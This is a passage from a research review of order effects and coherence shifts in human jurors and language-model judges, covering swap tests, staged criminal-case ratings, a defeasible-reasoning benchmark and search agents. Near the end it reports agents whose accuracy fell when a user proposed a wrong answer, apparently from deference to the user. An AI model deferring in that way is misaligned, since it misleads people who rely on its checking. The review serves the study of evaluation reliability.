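*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed the predictions for conflicting evidence. People gave more weight to later items (a recency effect), especially when the items were further apart. The effect persisted even after training designed to help them understand the task.

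The prediction changes if the person judges only once, at the end. The first item can then serve as the anchor, with a single adjustment for everything that follows. Suppose two items of +0.4 come before two of −0.4. Updating after each item leaves belief at 0.30. Anchoring on the first item, at 0.70, and adjusting once for the average of the other three leaves it at 0.61. If the negative items come first, the results are 0.70 with step-by-step updating and 0.39 with a single adjustment. The same person, with the same constants, therefore shows recency when asked after every item and primacy when asked once. Hogarth and Einhorn also expected complex material to produce recency in either case, so the switch to primacy is only a tendency.

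Asking a judge to rate every speech as it arrives may itself change the test's result. In *The cost of asking*, White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020) showed people pairs of unrelated stimuli, such as advertisements, one appealing and one not. Each participant rated the same second stimulus twice, once after rating the first and once after only looking at it. When the first advertisement was appealing and the second was not, people gave the second a lower score if they had rated the first. White and colleagues then found the same kind of effect in staff opinion surveys, over four experiments with 868 people. The stimuli did not bear on a common verdict, so a coherence shift is an unlikely cause. The version of the test that hides a model judge's earlier answers avoids the problem.

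In the belief-adjustment model, an item against the lean has more effect than it would on an undecided person. In the example, the item rated −0.4 lowers the log odds by 0.85 from a belief of 0.50 and by 1.17 from a belief of 0.70. A coherence shift would reduce the item's effect. One judge can show both effects, because the model increases the adjustment weight while a coherence shift changes how the judge evaluates the item. If a judge at 0.70 underrates the item by a quarter, as −0.3, its belief falls by 0.21. An undecided judge that rates the item fairly lowers its belief by 0.20, so a record of only the beliefs before and after the item would show almost no difference in how far the two judges moved.

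Averages can also hide overreaction by a minority. In an experiment by Sarnoff, average beliefs were close to the statistical benchmark, but the quarter to a third of participants who were sensitive to order overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with their prior belief. Across the whole group, people also ended with more extreme beliefs when they updated step by step than when they received a summary of the same information, an error that reversing the order would not reveal.

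### What a careful judge may re-rate

An item's likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the judge's current odds, because each probability in the ratio is calculated assuming a particular answer is correct. Many other ratings rightly depend on those odds.

Suppose a source is reliable with probability 0.5. If it is reliable, it asserts the true answer. Otherwise, it picks A or B by coin flip. The source asserts B. If B is true, it does so with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If A is true, only a coin flip could produce this assertion, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 in favour of B for any judge.

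The probability that the source is reliable, given what it asserted, is

0.5 × P(B) / (0.5 × P(B) + 0.25)

where P(B) is the judge's probability for B beforehand. A judge who gave B 50% still rates the source's reliability at 50%. A judge who gave B 10% now rates it at about 17%. The second judge has lowered its opinion of a source that disagreed with it and has made no mistake. It has also given the assertion full weight, moving from 10% to 25% on B, just as the first moved from 50% to 75%.

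So if a judge that leans to A calls a speaker for B unreliable, or doubts the speaker's claims, that doesn't show whether the judge is biased. Asking "How convincing is this speech?" is nearly as uninformative, because the judge could take it to mean either credibility or weight. To test for bias, we should ask how much more probable the speech would be if one answer were true than if the other were. A fair judge's reply should not vary with a lean that came from independent evidence.

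Repetition by one source complicates even that question. Suppose a source asserts B twice and, if it is unreliable, flips a new coin each time. The two assertions together have a likelihood ratio of 0.625 / 0.125 = 5, so the second multiplies the odds by only 5/3, whereas alone it would have multiplied them by 3. Every fair judge should make this reduction, whichever way it leans. In a judge that still leans to A, the reduction looks like a coherence shift, because the second assertion opposes the lean and loses weight. But the assertion also loses weight for a judge that leans to B, even though it supports that lean, so comparing the two judges separates the legitimate reduction from the bias.

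Even the likelihood ratio can legitimately depend on the earlier lean if the source moves on to a different question. Suppose it now asserts C over D. A judge who still rates the source's reliability at 50% should use a likelihood ratio of 3, while one who has lowered that rating to 17% should use 1.4. The same reasoning applies when a debater makes several separate claims, since a judge who finds one claim implausible should trust the debater less on the next. A comparison with ratings of isolated items should therefore either include the source's earlier assertions in the baseline or use items from different, independent sources.

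Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed more generally when two careful people can shift their beliefs in opposite directions on the same evidence. Their analysis assumes that both people agree on how the relevant facts depend on one another and differ only in their starting beliefs. If background beliefs are connected to the data only through the hypothesis, both people must shift in the same direction. They can shift in opposite directions only if something besides the hypothesis also affects the data.

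Jern and colleagues' main example is a 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one that it doesn't. Both groups came away more convinced of their original view. Jern and colleagues assume that research results depend partly on what experts expect to find. If the expert consensus is right, a study points to the truth with probability 0.9. If the consensus is wrong, bias makes either result equally likely. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime and a 20% chance that experts agree with her. Bob's beliefs are the reverse.

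For Alice, a study that finds deterrence has a likelihood ratio of 3.2, and a study that finds none has a ratio of about 1/2. After reading both, she moves from 80% to about 88%, and Bob moves from 20% to about 12%. Alice seems to discount the inconvenient study because of her opinion of experts. If she had thought it 50% likely that the consensus favoured deterrence, the two studies would have cancelled exactly, however sure she was about the death penalty itself. She ends at 88% whichever study she reads first, so a verdict that changes with the order of the studies would still count against a judge.

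Jern and colleagues don't claim that the people in the 1979 study reasoned like this. The network also doesn't reproduce the finding that, in one order, supporters became slightly more convinced after reading the study that opposed their view. Divergence isn't typical of such networks either. When Jern and colleagues drew the probabilities at random, between 5% and 12% of the simulated cases produced it, depending on the network and how they drew the numbers. Their argument shows that polarisation alone doesn't prove irrationality, but not how often people or models have Alice's justification for it.

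However, Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions make predictable polarisation irrational, regardless of people's background beliefs or whom they trust. If someone had told Alice that she would read one study on each side, she should have moved to 88% then, before opening either. A debate judge knows from the start that it will hear an advocate for each answer. If its beliefs still drift predictably towards its first lean, background beliefs like Alice's cannot justify the drift under standard assumptions. Dorst defends some predictable polarisation as rational, but only by rejecting those assumptions.

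The same distinctions apply to the human evidence. In *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008) found that people changed their ratings of cues both when predicting the weather from forecasts and when comparing the sizes of cities. Lowering one's rating of a forecaster who contradicts the others can be sensible, as with the source that asserted B. A single city comparison whose answer one doesn't know is much harder to justify as a reason to change one's mind about whether being a state capital predicts a city's size. The shifts in the Quest students' ratings of the newspaper analogy are similarly hard to justify, because the verdict on Smith is not evidence about what the internet resembles.

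Even a judge that breaks the rules of probability might become more accurate by ignoring evidence that doesn't fit its beliefs, if enough of the evidence is wrong. In 2011, for example, physicists doubted a strong statistical result that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, and a faulty fibre-optic cable turned out to have caused it. Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulated agents that learn the probabilities of linked events from repeated observations. Some agents rejected any update that would make their beliefs less coherent. This made them more accurate when much of the evidence was wrong, but led them away from the truth when there was little noise or when the evidence was systematically biased.

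A debate resembles the biased case more than the noisy one because one advocate argues for the wrong answer throughout. If that advocate sways the judge early, filtering later evidence for coherence with that lean makes the error harder to correct.

### Does causal masking make the bias inevitable?

All these formal models describe how a reasoner behaves, regardless of how it is built. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that the architecture of language models makes primacy, anchoring and order dependence unavoidable. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A mechanism called attention passes information between tokens, and a causal mask restricts each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. The last token can therefore influence only the output, whereas earlier tokens can also influence how the model processes the tokens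 after them.

The proofs assume that attention weights are never negative, and that at least one token gives positive weight to an earlier one; that no token attends to a later one; and that the model's output depends on both the tokens' content and position. The first theorem states that, for at least one input, changing the order changes the output.

The third assumption, that position matters, already contains most of that conclusion. The proof is by contradiction. If no reordering ever changed the output, position would not matter, which contradicts the assumption. This step doesn't use the causal mask. A model with no mask, whose tokens could attend to both earlier and later ones, would satisfy the third assumption just as easily and be just as sensitive to order. Nor does reading in sequence necessarily make a judge sensitive to order. The even-handed judge in the worked example of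 log odds reads one item at a time, never looks ahead, and ends at 50% in either order.

The theorem doesn't establish primacy in the ordinary sense either, because Wu and colleagues define primacy bias as any absolute difference between the output for a sequence and the output for its reverse. A judge that always sided with the last speaker would have primacy bias under this definition.

Only a preliminary lemma gives a direction. It states that earlier positions always receive more total attention than later ones. Its algebra cancels the attention that later tokens give to the two positions being compared, which works only if they attend to both equally. In a sequence of three tokens, for example, the first can attend only to itself, the second might give 0.1 of its attention to the first and 0.9 to itself, and the third might give 0.1 to the first, 0.8 to the second and 0.1 to itself.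 The first token then receives 1.2 in total and the second receives 1.7, so the lemma's conclusion fails even though both of its assumptions hold. Attention that fades with distance, which Wu and colleagues assume elsewhere, also breaks the equality. Even where a first speech does receive the most attention, a judge could use that attention to find its flaws.

According to the second theorem, which is about anchoring, an answer must carry some information about any number the model saw before the question. Wu and colleagues estimate this at 3.2 nats (a unit of information) or more for a typical model. That estimate can't apply to a debate judge, because a verdict between two answers can carry at most 0.69 nats. A model can also attend to a number without the number affecting its answer, since later processing can discard it.

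According to the third theorem, the computation needed to remove order effects by averaging over every possible order grows as the factorial of the number of items. This is impractical for long lists, but a random sample of orders closely approximates the average. A judge comparing two answers needs only two runs for the exact average, one for each order.

None of the three theorems involves a lean. In a coherence shift, the weight of a later item depends on which answer is ahead and changes in that answer's favour. Recency, random sensitivity to wording and the belief-adjustment model's overreaction to opposing evidence would satisfy the theorems equally well.

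The experiments that accompany the proofs give evidence of primacy in anchoring. Wu and colleagues placed an irrelevant number at each of eight positions in a short text and asked 12 models for an estimate. A curve in which the number's influence declines the later it appears explained 89% of the variance in the results. However, the models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3, date from about 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old, and the task had no opposing sides.

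A first human study, with 289 people, found stronger anchoring when the number came before the background information than when it came after. Wu and colleagues report a standardised effect of 0.52, inside their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. But their means and standard deviations imply an effect of about 0.79, and their test statistic implies about 0.76, both above that range. The prediction was also loose, because it multiplies a term of only 0.05, derived from language models, by a scaling constant of between 7 and 11, calibrated on earlier studies of human anchoring.

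In a second study, 175 people made estimates while remembering a number of two or six digits. Remembering the longer number strengthened the effect of position, and people with better working memory showed a weaker effect (a correlation of −0.38). This suggests that limited working memory is a cause of human primacy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the architecture behind these models, don't share the human limit of about four items in working memory.

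In a causally masked model, a later lean can't change the internal representation of a speech the model has already read, whereas a verdict in the constraint network can change the activation of any item. A lean can still affect how the model processes each new speech, and how it uses the stored representation of the first speech if someone asks it to rate that speech again.

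## Tests that swap the order of answers

If an early lean changes how a judge weighs what comes next, its verdict on two answers of similar quality should sometimes depend on which one it reads first. The swap test measures that dependence, and it is easy to run because nobody has to know which answer is right.

### How to run the test

A tester shows the judge a question with answer A in the first slot and answer B in the second, and records which one it prefers. The tester then swaps the answers and asks again in a fresh context. Each verdict names a slot, so the tester has to translate it back into an answer. A judge that picks the first slot and then, after the swap, the second slot has chosen A both times. If it picks the first slot both times, it has chosen A and then B, which is a flip. The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of pairs.

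Without ties, a flip means the judge picked the same slot twice. Some flips can favour the first slot and others the second, so *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) also reports the net position bias, which is how far the first slot's share of all verdicts is from 50%. Suppose a judge picks the first slot twice on 12% of pairs and the second slot twice on 8%. Its flip rate is 20%, but the first slot wins 52% of the verdicts, so the net bias is 2 percentage points.

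Position bias became widely known in 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described it in AI models that judge chatbots, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues argued that language models are not fair evaluators.

### Flip rates in 2025 and 2026

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the swap test on 1,120 pairs of answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. These rates include pairs where the judge preferred an answer in one order and called a tie in the other, so they are higher than the rates of full reversals.

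They then compared 13 judges on easy pairs, with answers from six models of very different ability, and on hard pairs, with both answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge, with inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 14.3% of easy pairs and 43.6% of hard ones. The figures for people were 14.5% and 33.2%, but different people judged the two orders, so those figures also include ordinary disagreement between people.

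Norman and colleagues found lower flip rates. The median across 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench.

Coherence shifting predicts more flips on close pairs because a small lean can decide them, but so can any other small disturbance, including chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges changed some verdicts on identical prompts, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

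### Separating bias from chance

An audit from October 2026 handles this by sending every prompt twice. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. For the position test, each judge compared the answers to 439 questions twice in the original order and once in the swapped order. The measure is

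excess = share of verdicts that change after a swap − share that change on a plain repeat

Suppose a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 by chance, and the swap independently changes 20. Chance undoes about 2 of those 20 and changes about 8 of the other 80, so 26 verdicts differ after the swap. Subtracting the 10 expected by chance leaves 16, slightly below the true 20. This method can understate a bias but not overstate it, provided that the rate of chance changes is the same with and without the swap.

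| Kind of judge | Excess flips per 100 pairs |
|---|---|
| Typed decision models | Jev 1.13: 8; Perplexity Decider: 8; D1: 12; Clef: 14; Solar Decide: 15; Kev 4B: 19; Clef Flash: 19; Tev1 4B: 24 |
| Language models from 2024 or earlier | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 37; GPT-4o: 21 |
| Language models from 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 1; GPT-6.1 Sol: 3; Claude Sonnet 5.5: 3; Qwen3.8-27B: 6; Claude Haiku 5.5: 6 |

The correction matters most for inconsistent judges. Qwen3.8-27B changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap, but that overstates its position bias because it also changed about 9% when given the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above 5 per 100. By that rule, all eight typed models and both older language models have a position bias, and none of the 2026 language models does.

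Perplexity Decider and Clef are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, and both have a larger excess than it does. The typed models had extra training and, unlike the language models, didn't write a short explanation before their verdict. The audit can't show which of these differences matters.

Swapping the answers can shift a typed model's probability without changing its verdict. On about a fifth of the swapped pairs, the median typed model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10. Less confident verdicts also flipped more often. Across most of the audit's bias tests, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

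A judge with little position bias on one task may have more on another. Norman and colleagues measured a net position bias of only 4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on chatbot answers. When *BayesJudge* (2026) had the same model compare summaries, the model's choice depended on the order in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it picked whichever summary came second, and in only one did it pick whichever came first.

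### Order effects among score options

Order affects judges even when they assess only one answer. Many judges score a text against a rubric, which lists the possible scores and describes each one. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options on a five-point rubric so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by the order should then choose each position 20% of the time.

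The six open-weight judges differed in which option they favoured. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, choosing it 26% of the time when scoring stories. Gemma-3-27B favoured the last, choosing it 31% of the time when scoring summaries and the first only 12%. GPT-OSS-120B chose almost evenly. The text being judged stayed in the same place and wasn't compared with another, so these preferences can't come from a lean towards one of two answers.

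The order of the options also affected which answer won. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers by their scores, first using the usual order and then averaging over ten balanced orders. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it differed on 21% to 38%. Order can change individual scores without favouring any one position overall, just as flips can cancel out in the net bias.

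Some prompts ask for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance. Changing the order of the criteria changed the scores significantly in 58 of 60 tests, by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale. A coherence shift could contribute, because the judge has already written its earlier scores when it gives the later ones. But it would raise the later scores of texts whose first scores were high and lower those of texts whose first scores were low, and these changes could cancel out in an average over all the texts. Measuring the effect separately in each group would be a better test.

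### Verdicts read too early

Part of a measured position bias can come from how the tester reads the verdict. A language model scores every possible next token before it writes anything. To save time, some evaluation tools compare only the scores of the two verdict labels, such as X and Y, at the first token. But the judge might have started with reasoning instead of a label.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested how this shortcut affects flip rates. Three small Qwen3 judges would not have started their replies with a label on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model and the labels. On 924 such pairs, the first-token reading flipped 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judges wrote out their reasoning first. In 827 of the 829 first-token flips, the reading favored whichever answer came first.

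The shortcut affected accuracy much less, changing it by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so a tester who checks only accuracy could easily miss the problem. The evidence for the artefact comes only from Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters. The Llama and Phi judges in the study almost always started with a label, and companies don't expose the scores needed to test most frontier models. The artefact also can't explain all the bias in the typed decision models, since five of the eight favoured the second slot.

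The obvious way to track a judge's lean through a debate is to read its probability from the first token after each speech. If the judge hasn't yet committed, this could produce what looks like a strong early lean towards the first answer, which is a particular hazard for research on coherence shifting. Testers need to check how often their judge starts its reply with a label in their own setup, because the rate varies a lot. Just changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the rate from 51% to 68% for Qwen3-8B.

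### Three causes of a flip

Even a clean swap test can't separate a slot preference from a coherence shift. A third possible cause is weaker attention to the middle of the prompt. The first answer ends in the middle of the prompt and the second ends near its close, so the judge could give less weight to a decisive last step when the answer comes first.

One way to test for a slot preference is to put the same answer in both slots. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) did this 4,000 times per judge, with verdicts from −2 (second slot much better) to +2 (first slot much better). Nemotron-3-Nano returned a tie only 42.3% of the time, and its average verdict was +0.92. It also judged 500 pairs of answers in both orders. Averaging the two verdicts on each pair cancels any preference for the answer itself and leaves the preference for the slot, which averaged +0.89.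 Because the two figures are so close, a fixed slot preference probably explains most of Nemotron's order dependence.

Qwen3.5-9B is harder to interpret. It called a tie on 99.6% of the identical pairs, but favoured the second slot by 0.33 when the answers differed. Order may have changed how it weighed the content, or it may have had a slot preference that was hidden on identical pairs because it recognised duplicates and called them ties. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) makes the second explanation more plausible. In its tests, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 identical, non-blank pairs. But when the two answers met the same requirements in different words, it picked the same slot in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs. Equally good answers in different words are therefore a better test for slot preference than exact copies.

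With more than two options, neglect of the middle makes a different prediction, that the last option should do better than those in between. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose among four images, each of which appeared once in every slot. It chose the first slot 52.5% of the time, the second 20.4%, the third 14.4% and the last 12.8%. It still strongly preferred the first image when arbitrary codes replaced the letter labels. Neglect of the middle doesn't explain this pattern, though results for images may not carry over to long answers.

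None of these checks measures whether the judge has re-rated the content. Feng and colleagues came closer by comparing judges' direct scores for single answers with their pairwise verdicts. For GPT-5-Chat, the scores and verdicts agreed on 77.7% of easy pairs but only 41.5% of hard ones. Judges evidently assess an answer differently when they compare it with another, although tied scores may account for some of the disagreement. The comparison also doesn't record which answer the judge favoured before it read the other.

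The missing measurement is the comparison of isolated ratings with ratings in sequence, applied here to the second answer's merits and flaws, with the lean measured after the first answer. Suppose a judge rates a certain merit of the second answer at +2 in isolation and a certain flaw at −2. The three causes would then produce ratings like these:

| Cause of the flips | Merit, judge leans to first answer | Flaw, judge leans to first answer | Merit, judge leans to second answer | Flaw, judge leans to second answer |
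|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot preference | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Weaker attention | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Coherence shift | +1 | −3 | +3 | −1 |

A preference for one position changes the verdict but not the ratings. Weaker attention brings every rating closer to zero, whichever way the judge leans. Only a coherence shift makes the flaw look worse when the judge leans one way and the merit look better when it leans the other way. The test should use merits and flaws that the first answer has no bearing on, so that a careful judge has no reason to re-rate them.

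A coherence shift can also happen without causing any flips. A language-model judge has usually read both answers before it writes anything, so it might settle on the better answer in either order and then underrate the other. The low excess rates of the 2026 language models are therefore good evidence that the answer shown first doesn't strongly sway the judge, at least in short comparisons, but much weaker evidence against coherence shifting.

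## Tests that give models evidence in stages

Staged tests release the evidence in parts, and some ask the model for a verdict after each part. These verdicts show whether the model changes its judgment when the evidence changes direction. A swap test usually can't detect a lean as it forms, because the judge sees both answers before it writes anything.

### Criminal cases in two halves

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) report the test most like the juror experiments. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, copying an experiment on people by Wojciechowski and colleagues (2025). Each case opens with the charge, followed by one part that suggests guilt and one that suggests innocence, in either order.

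Each model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half the conditions it gave one rating at the end, and in the other half it also gave one after the first part. Each model completed 720 trials, each in a fresh context. The human data consist of 715 final ratings by 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background.

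| Who rated | Number of ratings | Guilt, incriminating part last | Guilt, exonerating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | one | 4.77 | 3.54 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | two | 6.04 | 4.24 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | one | 5.02 | 4.79 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | two | 5.35 | 4.75 | 0.60 |
| People | one | 5.38 | 4.54 | 0.84 |
| People | two | 5.77 | 4.00 | 1.77 |

Both models and the people showed recency, and the effect was smallest in GPT-5.2. These are raw averages, and the six cases differed from one another far more than the conditions did. A program randomly chose the case for each model trial, so an uneven mix of cases alone could produce a gap of 0.2. But GPT-5.2 showed recency under all four sets of instructions that Bessis and colleagues tried, so an uneven mix is unlikely to explain it.

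The intermediate rating affected people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 differently. In people, it increased the influence of whatever came last, raising guilt ratings by 0.39 when the incriminating part came second and lowering them by 0.54 when the exonerating part did. White and colleagues had found the same pattern with advertisements. In GPT-4o, it raised guilt ratings in both orders, by 1.27 and 0.70. In GPT-5.2, it raised them by 0.33 when the incriminating part came last and made almost no difference when the exonerating part did.

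This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early lean makes a judge underrate later evidence against it. A judge that reads the exonerating part first should lean towards innocence, and stating that lean as a number should, if anything, make it harder to change. The judge should then give a lower final rating of guilt, but both models and the people gave a higher one. GPT-4o's results in the other order do fit this idea, since it ended closer to guilt after reading the incriminating part first and rating the defendant. But if being asked twice generally pushes judges towards guilt, that would explain the results in both orders.

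Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have anchored on its own first rating. Anchoring doesn't explain why final ratings rose when the exonerating part came first, unless the first rating was already high. Their analysis covers only final ratings, so it doesn't show whether that was the case. They propose replacing the intermediate rating with a question unrelated to guilt, to see whether any extra question has the same effect.

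The belief-adjustment model predicts more recency when people judge after every item, and the difference between the orders grew with the second rating in all three groups. That model doesn't obviously explain GPT-4o's rise in both orders. The recency could also come from position in the prompt, because the last part of the case is nearest the question. The final ratings can't rule out a coherence shift, because recency can occur alongside distorted ratings of evidence, as it did in Carbone's mock jurors.

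Three altered system prompts (the general instructions a model receives before its task) did little to help. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, one to take its time and reason carefully, and one to be ready to justify its judgment from the details of the case. The careful-reasoning prompt cut GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, and the other two made no reliable difference. In GPT-5.2, the justification prompt roughly doubled the order effect, and both the justification and legal-expert prompts increased the effect of the intermediate rating. All the prompts still required a bare number as the answer, so the models could not write out any reasoning. Bessis and colleagues avoided written reasoning because it would have overlapped with the intermediate rating.

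### Verdicts that rarely move

Other studies have found the opposite problem, that verdicts hardly change in response to what comes later. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduced JuryBench, a set of 500 fictional criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer checked. Twenty models each played 12 jurors, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The jurors decided each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant offered a justification, expressed remorse or appealed for sympathy. The verdict was equally severe both times in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model.

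Wu compares this to a claim from research on real juries that about 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening remarks. But the juror prompt presents a complete case file and asks for one verdict, so a model had not already given a verdict when it read the statement. The statements may also have been weak evidence. Twelve members of the public decided 25 of the cases both before and after reading the statement, and they chose the same severity 70% of the time. The models' rates on those cases ranged from 62% to 89%. These similar rates are not evidence of a shared cause, because the people had committed to an earlier verdict and the models hadn't.

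The statements also made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models, partly because some jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt. In one example, a GPT-4o Mini juror acquitted the defendant without the statement but convicted with it, which is the opposite of interpreting new material to fit an early view.

Another JuryBench result looks more like the effect of a lean. In most of the models, a statement helped defendants more when their background matched the juror's politics, and no model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Sympathetic jurors evidently gave the same kind of plea more credit. However, their sympathy came from an assigned role, not evidence, and they were told in the prompt that their background might affect the decision.

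The clearest evidence of stickiness comes from *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), which does question the model at every stage. It generates puzzles about conclusions that hold until an exception arrives. For example, a model might read that tools are generally made of titanium and that a Zibber is a tool, and so conclude that the Zibber is made of titanium. A later fact might make the Zibber an exception. The objects have invented names so that models can't answer from memory, and a program works out the correct answer after each fact. Some puzzles use chains of general rules, as in the Zibber example, and others use categories that inherit properties from one another.

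After each new fact, the model says whether the conclusion holds (yes, no or unknown). Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation bias after yes answers, as the model's accuracy when the next fact supported the conclusion minus its accuracy when the next fact defeated it.

| Model | Gap on general rules (points) | Gap on inherited properties (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
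| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | −1 | 31 |

The bias was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and puzzle type tested. On general rules, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer on only 3.5% of the turns where it had to abandon a yes answer.

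A model that always repeated "yes" would get every supporting turn right and every defeating turn wrong, producing a gap of 100 points without weighing any evidence. The measure also omits the reverse case, in which the model has answered "no" and a new fact restores the conclusion, so it can't separate a tendency to repeat the previous answer from a general preference for "yes". Defeating facts may also be harder to reason about.

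For the general rules, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening, but revised its answer correctly on only 20% of those turns. Llama-3.1-70B's figures were 85% and 15%. Both models usually identified the direction of the evidence but kept their conclusion, which looks more like a failure to act on the evidence than a distorted reading of it. However, the labels record only direction, so they can't show whether a model gave an unwelcome fact too little weight.

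The answers depended heavily on which question came first. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the fact before the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B's rate of correct "weakening" labels fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%. They suggest that deciding whether the conclusion holds helps a model label the fact. A model that sticks to its yes might also think the new fact weakens the conclusion less. That would be a coherence shift, but showing it would require labels from a model with no previous answer. The order effect is a reason to run the questions in both orders when asking a judge to rate a speech and then give its verdict.

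Thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, cut Qwen3-32B's gap on general rules from 67 points to 1. But GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had a 67-point gap on the same puzzles, so reasoning doesn't reliably eliminate the gap.

### Agents that choose what to read

In the tests so far, the experimenter decides what the model reads. A search agent writes its own queries and chooses which documents to open, so an early lean could affect which evidence it finds as well as how it weighs that evidence. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about fictional people and events. For one question, about who directed a symposium in 2003, two documents name the wrong person, three name the right one and 15 are irrelevant. The first page of search results always lists one document of each kind.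 Xiao and Yu swapped only the order of the two that name someone.

Each agent could search or open a document three times in total. Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models detectably more likely to give the wrong name, by between 8 percentage points (GLM-5) and 66 (MiniMax M2.5). The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to establish even the direction of the effect. When the prompt supplied all five relevant documents in full and the models did no searching, order detectably affected only Qwen3-Next, by 7.5 points.

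The difference may come from the evidence available rather than from searching. An agent that searches once can open two documents. If it opens one for each name, the evidence is tied, and it might choose the first name. Of all five documents, three support the right name and two support the other. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two settings differ in the evidence available. Supplying just the two competing documents in full, without a search, would show whether the tie is responsible.

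In the full-evidence setting, order may also have had some effect that a count of wrong names misses. GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly 125 times out of 200 with a wrong document first and 141 times with a right one first, and in nearly all of the remaining cases it declined to choose. GLM-5 answered correctly 60 times with a wrong document first and 73 times with a right one first. Xiao and Yu shuffled the other documents separately for each condition, which may account for some of the difference.

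Records of which documents the agents opened help to distinguish failing to find opposing evidence from finding it but giving it too little weight. With the wrong document first, Claude Opus 5 opened a document with the right name in only 58 of 200 trials, and in those it never gave the wrong name. In the other 142, it gave the wrong name 43% of the time, so its primacy effect came from ending the search too soon. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a document with the right name in 193 trials but still gave the wrong name in 69% of them, siding with the document listed first despite having the opposing evidence in full. A coherence shift would produce this result, but so would a habit of breaking ties in favour of the first document.

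In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 44 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because their searches found less evidence against the suggestion. Three other models found opposing documents about as often as before but drew worse conclusions. In trials where they opened at least one such document, the share of answers giving the wrong name rose from 5% to 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 1% to 25% for GLM-5 and from 23% to 45% for MiniMax. The two Claude Sonnet models and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

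So in three models, opposing evidence carried less weight once someone had proposed an answer. An early lean would have this effect, but so would deference to the user. Xiao and Yu also had agents state their own hypothesis before searching, and this didn't detectably reduce accuracy in any of the nine models they could analyse. That favours deference as the explanation, although the agents were guessing about a fictional person before seeing any evidence, and such a guess hardly counts as a lean.

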